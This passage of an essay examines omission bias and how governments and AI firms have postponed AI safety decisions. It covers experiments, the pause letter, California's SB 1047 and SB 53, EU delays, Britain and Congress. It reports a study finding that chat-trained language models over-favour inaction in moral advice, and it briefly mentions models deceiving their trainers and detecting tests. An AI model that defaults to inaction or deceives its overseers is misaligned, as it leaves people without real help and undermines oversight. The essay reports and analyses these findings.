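Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether this research showed an omission bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise the objections. Vaccination is a poor test of a general preference for omission, because people may have fixed beliefs about matters of life and death. Asking parents for the highest risk they would accept also requires an awkward calculation, whereas real parents only decide whether to vaccinate. And people who see both versions of a story side by side may invent a difference between them.

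Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against giving children the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But a correlation among readers of one magazine can't show that the bias caused the resistance, because parents who already distrusted the vaccine might have given the same answers.

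Jamison and colleagues addressed the objection about side-by-side stories by showing each person only one ending of each story. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 313 Americans online and used the tennis and accident stories from 1991. People again judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations for the tennis story and 0.47 for the accident story. People also awarded the victims more compensation when the harm came from an act.

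The participants also rated the acts as more intentional, so some of the difference may reflect a reasonable guess about what John and the witness wanted. To measure causality, Jamison and colleagues asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which seems to be more about knowledge than causality. The replication therefore confirms that people judge omissions more leniently, but it is weaker evidence about why they do.

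In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people rated harmful acts 0.45 standard deviations more harshly than omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act is harsher than one of an omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 54% to 71%.

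The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had been more likely to publish positive results, though the effect remained after most corrections for this bias. So there is better evidence that the public will judge the foundation leniently for waiting than that the staff prefer to wait. The two may be connected, because people who expect leniency have a reason to wait.

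### Waiting to avoid blame

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) tested this connection with real money in *The omission strategy*. One player, the owner, had a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents and the owner nothing. That left both players worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents, so a taker who cared only about money had no reason to wait.

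When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's payment, 51% did. In a second experiment, which also offered an even split, the figure rose from 21% to 49%. Third players in the first experiment deducted an average of 20.8 cents from takers who took 90 cents, but only 14.4 cents from those who let the time run out, so waiting left takers with slightly more on average (70.6 cents rather than 69.2). When takers could reach the same outcome as waiting only by openly choosing it, third players punished that choice more than taking 90 cents, and few takers made it.

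DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban conclude that omission in this setting is a strategy rather than a bias. A legislator who expects voters to punish a bad law more than a bad delay may be reasoning correctly about re-election. The delay can still be worse for the public, but teaching the legislator about omission bias would do little to prevent it, because the legislator is responding to what voters punish. In the first experiment, the owners, unlike the third players, did not rate running out the clock as significantly less wrong than taking 90 cents. People harmed by a postponed decision may likewise care less than onlookers about whether the harm came from an act or an omission.

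People can judge an omission as harshly as an act when it is visibly a choice. In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) had participants judge people who let someone die, some of whom also pressed a button that had no effect on the victim. Participants condemned those who pressed the button as harshly as those who directly caused a death. *Fun With Causality and Morality*, a blog post by one of the experimenters, describes a railway control room with a button labelled "Maintain Route", which leaves a train on course to hit someone. Participants gave a man who pressed it about 22 years in prison, the same as someone who diverted a train to kill a person. They gave a bystander who pressed nothing a few years.

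DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban propose that people judge omissions less harshly because accusing someone is risky without evidence that others will accept, and an omission usually leaves very little. Spranca and colleagues had found that people seldom thought it mattered whether others could detect a wrong. But they varied whether anyone could see a theft, whereas pressing the useless button proves that the person considered the options and chose. Pressing it may also make the person seem more callous.

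A recorded decision to wait resembles the button. If the foundation's board votes to postpone the grant and keeps minutes, nobody can later say that the question never came up. By this reasoning, after a disaster the public would judge that board more harshly than a board that let the application sit in an inbox. That would give decision-makers a reason to postpone without a vote, which is unfortunate because a recorded postponement is easier to question and correct. But minutes can also give the board's reasons, which the button could not, and good reasons might protect the board, though the experiment did not test this.

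Leniency towards omissions can also have a practical purpose. When there is litter on a beach, usually one person dropped it and dozens could have picked it up, so it is easier to punish the litterer. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, tested this idea with 580 people in groups of five. Pressing a red button earned a player 40 units but cost a victim 120. Other players could pay 40 to press a green button that restored the victim's money. In one version the harm required one act and two omissions, and in the other, two acts and one omission.

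Players still preferred to punish the acts when punishing the single omission would have been more efficient, though efficiency had a small effect. They also punished many of the omissions, and a substantial share of players thought it equally fair to punish both. In AI, a few companies build frontier models and many people could help restrain them. Concentrating on the companies may therefore be efficient, even for someone who thinks allowing harm is as bad as doing it.

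### Putting off a hard choice

People also postpone decisions because they find it hard to choose between good options. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described a shop with a one-day sale on compact disc players. When the shop offered one popular player at a low price, 66% of people said they would buy it and 34% preferred to wait and learn more. When it also offered a better player at a higher price, 46% preferred to wait. The first player was still as good a bargain, but people now had a reason to buy either one and no easy way to decide between them.

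Tversky and Shafir published a second experiment the same year, in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. Students imagined that they could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a hard exam. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought it, and so did 57% of those told they had failed. But when the result was due in two days, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Many seem to have paid to wait for information that would not have changed their choice. Tversky and Shafir suggested that those who passed wanted to celebrate and those who failed wanted consolation, while those who didn't know had no clear reason to go.

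The foundation's staff could make the same mistake by waiting for a poll of voters. They might fund the campaign if the poll showed strong support for a pause, because the campaign could win, and also if it showed weak support, because the public needed persuading. They would then be delaying the grant only to explain it better.

One delay can also make the next more likely. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes inaction inertia, in which people who have passed up an attractive opportunity tend to turn down a later, less attractive one, even if it is worth taking. A legislature that let a strong AI bill lapse might therefore reject a weaker one the next year. Conversely, people who have agreed to a small action can become more willing to take a larger one. If this carries over to policy, a modest registration rule could make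 later restrictions easier to pass, as some opponents of such rules fear.

### When people expect action

In other situations people act too readily. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied 286 penalty kicks in professional football. The goalkeepers stayed in the centre for about 6% of the kicks, or about 18, and saved a third of these, compared with about 13% or 14% when they dived to one side. The researchers suggested that goalkeepers would feel worse about a goal if they had stood still, because everyone expects them to dive. But 18 kicks is a small sample, and players would aim at the centre less if goalkeepers stood still more often.

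Regret also depends on what happened before. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, two investors lose the same amount, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. Most people think the one who switched will feel worse. Feldman and colleagues describe later work by Marcel Zeelenberg and others in which an earlier loss led people to expect a change. This weakened the usual pattern and could reverse it, so that people expected more regret from doing nothing. Participants in Jamison and colleagues' replication also thought that John and the witness would regret their omissions slightly more than their acts, perhaps because participants imagined the two wishing they had done more to get what they wanted.

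People can also favour action in business decisions. In one scenario from *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), a manager could change a production process. People thought changing the process was better than leaving it alone when the manager did not know the result, or knew that it improved on the old process. They thought changing it was worse only when the manager learned that the other option would have done better still.

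Omission bias does not apply equally to everyone who makes decisions about AI. People at a frontier developer expect new models, so to an engineer there, stopping a training run may feel more like the conspicuous act than continuing it. Feldman and colleagues note that in a society that values action highly, people may see a modest step as doing nothing. A regulator usually has to justify a new rule more than the lack of one. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though, the public may expect the regulator to respond, which would make waiting harder to defend. Fear of blame could then lead to a hasty law instead of a delay.

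### Which status quo?

Omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, is easy to confuse with status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. The two usually coincide because keeping things as they are seldom requires action. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment that separated them by making people act to keep the status quo. Most people then preferred to do nothing and let the status quo change. But Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found some attachment to the status quo that omission bias did not explain.

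A preference for the status quo and a preference for inaction can lead to opposite policies on AI. Someone who wants to keep the world as it is in December 2026 would have to support a halt, because AI will change that world if developers continue, whereas someone who prefers not to act will let it change. A politician who opposes a pause because it is too radical a step may therefore be preserving current laws while allowing AI to change the way people live.

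Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for status quo bias in 2006. It applies to people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity. If they think reducing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they can't, they may prefer that level only because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. People who oppose raising it rarely want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current average were ideal.

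The same test applies to a legislator who opposes slowing AI development. If the legislator would also oppose a public programme to double its speed, they need to explain why the present speed is about right. That speed results from investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies, none of which is directed at finding the speed that is best for the public. Someone who wants faster development and someone who wants slower development both pass the test, because each favours a change in one direction, so the test doesn't show which of them is right.

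The legislator may have a good answer. Changing the speed of development creates problems of its own, such as the enforcement and secrecy that Bostrom fears from a pause. Those problems can justify leaving development alone even if a different speed would have been better, but they count only against the available ways of slowing AI and don't support the present speed itself. The legislator could separate the two issues by imagining that a chip shortage is about to halve the pace, and that governments could offset it by building factories at public expense. If the legislator would rather let the pace fall, they apparently prefer slower development and object only to the means of achieving it.

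The test is harder to apply because the baseline keeps changing. By METR's estimates, the growth rate of AI time horizons nearly doubled between its 2025 paper and November 2026. Someone who thought the pace was right at both times must explain why the right pace rose so much. One possible explanation is that safety methods improved as quickly, but that needs evidence. "Leave things as they are" is also ambiguous. It could mean keeping today's models (which requires a halt), keeping today's growth rate, or letting growth continue to accelerate. Postponing a decision usually leaves that choice to the developers.

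### Advice from language models

People who put off decisions about AI may now ask an AI model whether to wait. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared such models' advice with people's judgments. The study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct alongside 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. In these, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

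A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so they could reverse their advice when the wording of the question changed. If an official asked such a model "Should we pass this bill now?" and later "Should we postpone this bill?", it might advise against both. Asking both questions is an easy way to check for this. Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

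They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Training a model to seem helpful and harmless may therefore teach it that the safe answer is to do nothing.

Developers have since replaced the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, and newer ones may behave differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers to moral questions, and concluded that earlier claims about language models' moral judgments did not hold. Cheung and colleagues did vary their wording and found the preference for inaction across several types of dilemma,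 which makes their result harder to dismiss. But they did not study whether people follow the models' advice, so its effect on actual decisions is unknown.

### Do the experiments debunk the doctrine?

If people favour omissions even when there is no good reason to, the doctrine of doing and allowing might be just this bias expressed in philosophical language. This is a debunking argument, which is meant to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it.

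The experiments can't show on their own that the preference for omission is a mistake, because most of them assume that the doctrine of a moral difference between acts and omissions is false. Spranca and colleagues say they call the preference a bias because they assume no such difference in their cases. They define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals. By that standard, someone whose goals include not killing anyone could prefer an omission without making a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is clearest where the doctrine doesn't apply, such as when patients choose a treatment for themselves. Nobody's rights are at stake when a patient accepts a 15% risk to escape a 20% one, but some people still preferred to do nothing.

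A more specific debunking argument begins with another experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Participants chose between two plans for dealing with a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one plan would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain plan. Only 22% chose it when the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under it. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording determines which one they see. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz used such results to question the doctrine. If I kill you, you lose your life, whereas if I fail to save you, you only miss the gain of being rescued, so our reaction to killing might be only a reaction to loss.

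Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town, and a healthy person is blocking the road. If you stop, the five will lose lives they now have, just as the person in the road will if you drive on. It still seems wrong to run the person over. Kamm also argues that the wording can't change which acts count as doing harm, because the right comparison is usually with what would happen if the agent did not intervene.

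Camilla Colombo objects that this comparison already assumes a particular account of the doctrine. She does not reject the doctrine, and thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. She considers it reliable in ordinary cases but less so in strange or vaguely described ones. Postponing a decision about frontier AI is hardly an ordinary case, so if Colombo is right, we can trust our reaction to someone who pushes a boulder onto Charlie more than our reaction to a foundation that waits a year.

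Research on how people judge causes leads to a similar disagreement. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that people first judge who caused an outcome and who intended it, and base their moral judgments on that. In their example, John rolls a ball towards some pins and Jane lets a ball roll into them, and people may think John did more to knock the pins down. If people excuse omissions because they think omissions cause less, no survey could settle whether they are right about causes. Spranca and colleagues think it matters only whether another choice would have changed the outcome. Woollard, by contrast, thinks it matters whether a person's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, so people who see John and Jane differently may have noticed a real difference.

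Other experiments weaken the evidence that defenders of the doctrine draw from people's reactions to cases. In 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that moral disapproval affects whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already disapproves of AI companies may therefore say that a company "caused" a harm, while an admirer may say that it "failed to prevent" the harm. Neither can then use that description as independent evidence of how much the company is to blame.

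### People who work on AI

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who had little or no experience of the decisions they were imagining. None of the experiments tested the staff of AI companies, foundations or safety groups. Their extra time and knowledge, and colleagues who can disagree with them, might reduce the bias, though the need to protect their reputations might increase it.

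Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, argue that psychological biases could distort the decisions of AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They base this on research into other subjects, and propose experiments to test their predictions about AI. They also suggest remedies, such as listing more options before choosing one and showing each member of a board the options in a different order.

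A simple experiment could test grantmakers for omission bias. Half of them would read that a grant will go ahead unless they stop it, and the other half that it will go ahead only if they approve it. The proposal, the evidence and the cost of changing course would be the same for both groups. If many more grants went ahead in the first group, the grantmakers would be favouring whatever happens when they do nothing. The result would not show which grants deserved the money. A biased grantmaker can be right to wait, so someone who suspects the foundation's staff of bias would still have to address the staff's reasons for the year of study.

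## What happened when AI safety decisions were postponed

The foundation's staff want a year because they expect to know more by then. Governments and companies have been putting off AI safety decisions for similar reasons since 2023, and enough time has passed to judge some of those delays. A delay can fail to help because nobody learns anything useful, or because people don't act on what they learn.

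### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and that developers help policymakers design regulators, liability rules and ways of tracing AI-generated content.

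No government imposed a moratorium, and the companies went on competing. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in six months. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how governments began studying AI safety without halting development. Britain funded a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, the United States launched its own institute in November 2023, and the G7 countries produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

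By 2025 many politicians had lost interest in the risks. Britain and the United States refused to sign a Paris summit statement that discussed AI ethics, and a G7 statement on AI that year didn't contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition between countries, pressure from industry and AI's growing success. AI's success is a reason to want more AI, but none of these causes involved discovering that the dangers were smaller than the signatories had feared.

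*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline falls more than three and a half years after the letter asked for independent audits.

A pause might not have produced the protocols sooner. Six months is very little time for such work, and two years later proved too short for the European Union to prepare the technical standards for its AI law. In September 2023 the signatories could easily have had only half-written protocols and been forced to choose between extending the pause and abandoning it. Opponents can add that the models trained in those six months caused no catastrophe, although that doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

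The institute later called for a ban with no fixed length. Its September 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Those conditions specify what people would need to learn, but meeting them could take decades.

### California's year of study

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the largest AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled.

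Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the system for something risky. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

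Newsom commissioned the study the same day. According to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), three academics would help lead it, and he would work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. The delay therefore came with a question to study and a rough date for returning to the subject.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results the following June. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, had also led the 2024 proposal that policymakers should demand strong evidence before adopting the rules that would commit them most. The report nevertheless gave several reasons not to wait for harm. One was that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would be destructive. Another was that the history of the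 internet suggested early technical choices can persist long after people notice the risks.

It also recorded how much had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Several companies' models had shown signs of deceiving the people who trained them, and some could tell when they were being tested. Evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown even in the three months since the draft. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people, grow about sevenfold in a year.

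Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put the findings into a new bill within weeks (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it as SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. Its opening findings repeat some of the study's principles almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). California therefore seems to be a case where people learned while they waited and then used what they had learned.

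When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its singling out the largest models, but SB 53 does so too. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million a year. SB 53 is also milder than SB 1047, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, though the evidence of danger had grown. Bommasani and colleagues recommended measures that would produce more evidence, but they declined to argue for or against any particular law and had not found that strict rules would be a mistake.

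A defender of the delay can argue that California was right to start with disclosure rules, because they let the state find out whether it needs stricter ones. SB 53 may also have been easier for other states to copy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But it is hard to tell whether the study changed what Newsom was willing to sign.

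The law may also miss some of the evidence it was meant to collect. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts if it leads to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured. A near miss counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, and did so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it is the sort of warning that a state trying to learn would want.

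### Promises with a trigger

By 2025 many developers had published frameworks in which they promised to take some action if a model reached a specified level of capability. In the strictest form, the company would pause until it had better safeguards. Such a promise postpones a costly measure until there is evidence that it is needed, but sets a capability level instead of a date as the trigger.

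Bommasani and colleagues describe some models that came close to those levels. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, which it required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May it applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level.

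Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to a finished model is a good example of acting without waiting for proof. The company added them because it was uncertain, whereas governments have more often responded to uncertainty by holding back. But a company gives up much less by adding safeguards than by stopping work on its next model, so this decision is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to pause. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its models had misbehaved.

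California law now gives these promises some force. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its published framework. It can still weaken a promise to pause, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require a framework to include a pause.

Campaigners think this is too weak. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that the public and lawmakers have no meaningful way to tell whether companies keep their own commitments. Their letter (ARI, 2026) welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness but said that the companies still decide how far that openness goes. A trigger is useful only if someone outside the company can check whether a model has reached it.

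### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The stated reason for the delay was that compliance had become more of a burden than legislators had expected, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check companies'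 compliance.

Legislators were therefore allowing time for preparation, and no finding about the dangers of AI would end the delay early. This can be a sensible reason to wait, because a company that must meet a rule before anyone has explained how may waste money on the wrong precautions or drop a useful product. But people rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will lack a protection they would otherwise have had, and must rely on older laws. The delay also excuses the officials and standards bodies whose lateness caused it. The new dates are fixed, as the old ones were, and legislators could use the same argument to postpone them in 2027 if the standards are late again.

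This retreat was narrower than it may sound. The law firm Steptoe points out that the Omnibus did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025 and bear most directly on frontier developers. The speed of frontier development also matters less for a hiring tool than for a system that might escape its developer's control.

The same regulation shows how quickly legislators can act on a harm they can see. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It cites the spread of such systems since the Act was adopted, and describes the need to ban "nudification" apps as urgent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties. It is harder to show that preventing a future catastrophe is urgent,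 because it has no victims yet.

### Britain's bill

Kraus noted in August 2025 that Britain had published a plan for AI's opportunities but was still putting off AI legislation. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The same month, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control.

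The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasoning, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), was that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power supplies and data centres to build it and because its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. A lawyer quoted in the article said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Even if Narayan were right, a British ban on building such models wouldn't protect anyone in Britain from models built in California.

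The government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain. Burnham read this out to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

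The warning led Burnham to create a Cabinet committee on AI, offer the institute's help to other countries, and promise to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20, but the government did not bring forward a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants countries to agree on common principles first, with a summit in November 2027 as the target, and that the government has no timetable for its own law.

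There is a real argument for that order, since most frontier models come from abroad and firms in a race have more reason to accept rules that also bind their rivals. But Britain could pass a law while it negotiates, and it may be more persuasive if it has already bound its own companies. The government hasn't said what it will do if the summit fails, or what evidence would make it legislate sooner. Burnham did accept that technology might move fast enough to require safeguards before the summit. If METR's latest trend continues, time horizons will be about ten times longer by then.

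Britain is the clearest case of a government that learned more about AI safety but still postponed its decision. It was one of the best-informed governments in the world on the subject, and had paid for the institute that informed it.

### Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Three more in the Senate had no timetable for a vote. Congress never announced that it was waiting, and it never named a question it needed answered before acting.

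Hashim and colleagues compare three more serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

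Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait", and if METR's November trend held, time horizons would grow about 32-fold in the meantime. But Europe's experience suggests the drafters had a reason for the delay. A regulator has to hire people and write standards before it can enforce them, and the EU failed to finish in two years. A law that took effect at once might be postponed later. To cover the gap, the draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous work almost immediately, so the government would have some protection while it prepared the other measures. Britain and the EU could have combined delay with a similar temporary power.

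### Rules that aged badly

Some of the history also supports waiting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and built it mainly around the uses of AI systems. General-purpose models didn't fit because they have no single use. Kraus recounts that France proposed extending the Act to them in 2022, and that about 18 months later France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, partly to protect companies like Mistral. The rules survived in the final Act. If the EU had passed its first draft quickly, the law would have largely failed to cover the models people now worry about most.

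The EU would not clearly have done better by writing nothing in 2021. Early rules do the most harm when they are hard to change, but the EU's was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. Legislators therefore had a text to amend, and they finished a law covering general-purpose models while Britain and the United States had none.

Fixed computing thresholds have aged differently. They are attractive because a company can tell before training whether the rule will apply. But Bommasani and colleagues explain that developers have found ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. They have also learned to improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count. Suppose the computing needed for a dangerous capability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years,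 and a law with a 10²⁶ threshold would no longer cover it.

So Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was good, but waiting a year didn't produce a better measure. SB 53 manages the problem instead of solving it. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller developers' models might become dangerous, and that it might then need another law.

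### Questions and dates

Of these government delays, only California's began with both a question to answer and a rough date for a decision, and only California's has ended in one. Europe has set dates but no question, while Britain, for its bill, and Congress have set neither. This fits the earlier argument that a justified delay needs a possible finding that could change the choice and a time to make that choice.

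These cases don't establish that setting a question and a date makes people decide. A governor who already means to sign something is more likely to promise an answer by next year, so the promise may be a sign of willingness rather than a cause of it. The cases are also few and hand-picked, and they are well known partly because the delays were controversial. Few people would have heard about an official who quietly shelved a bad rule and prevented a lot of trouble.

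No one can observe what earlier action would have done. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, OpenAI might have had better control of its agents by July 2026. It might also have had the same controls and more paperwork, or a court might have struck the law down. But the cases do make it possible to check the reasons people gave when they asked for more time.

| Postponed decision | Question | Date | Position in December 2026 |
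|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing beyond GPT-4, 2023 | The letter proposed a task: shared safety protocols | Six months proposed, never adopted | No general pause |
| California's frontier law, 2024 | Where AI capabilities and risks were heading | Next legislative session | Milder law signed after a year |
| Company safeguards, 2025 | Has the model reached the set level? | None, only a trigger | Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 |
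| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | None, waiting for standards | December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties pending |
| British AI bill | None stated | None for the bill | No bill |
| US federal frontier law | None stated | None | Three main proposals, none passed |
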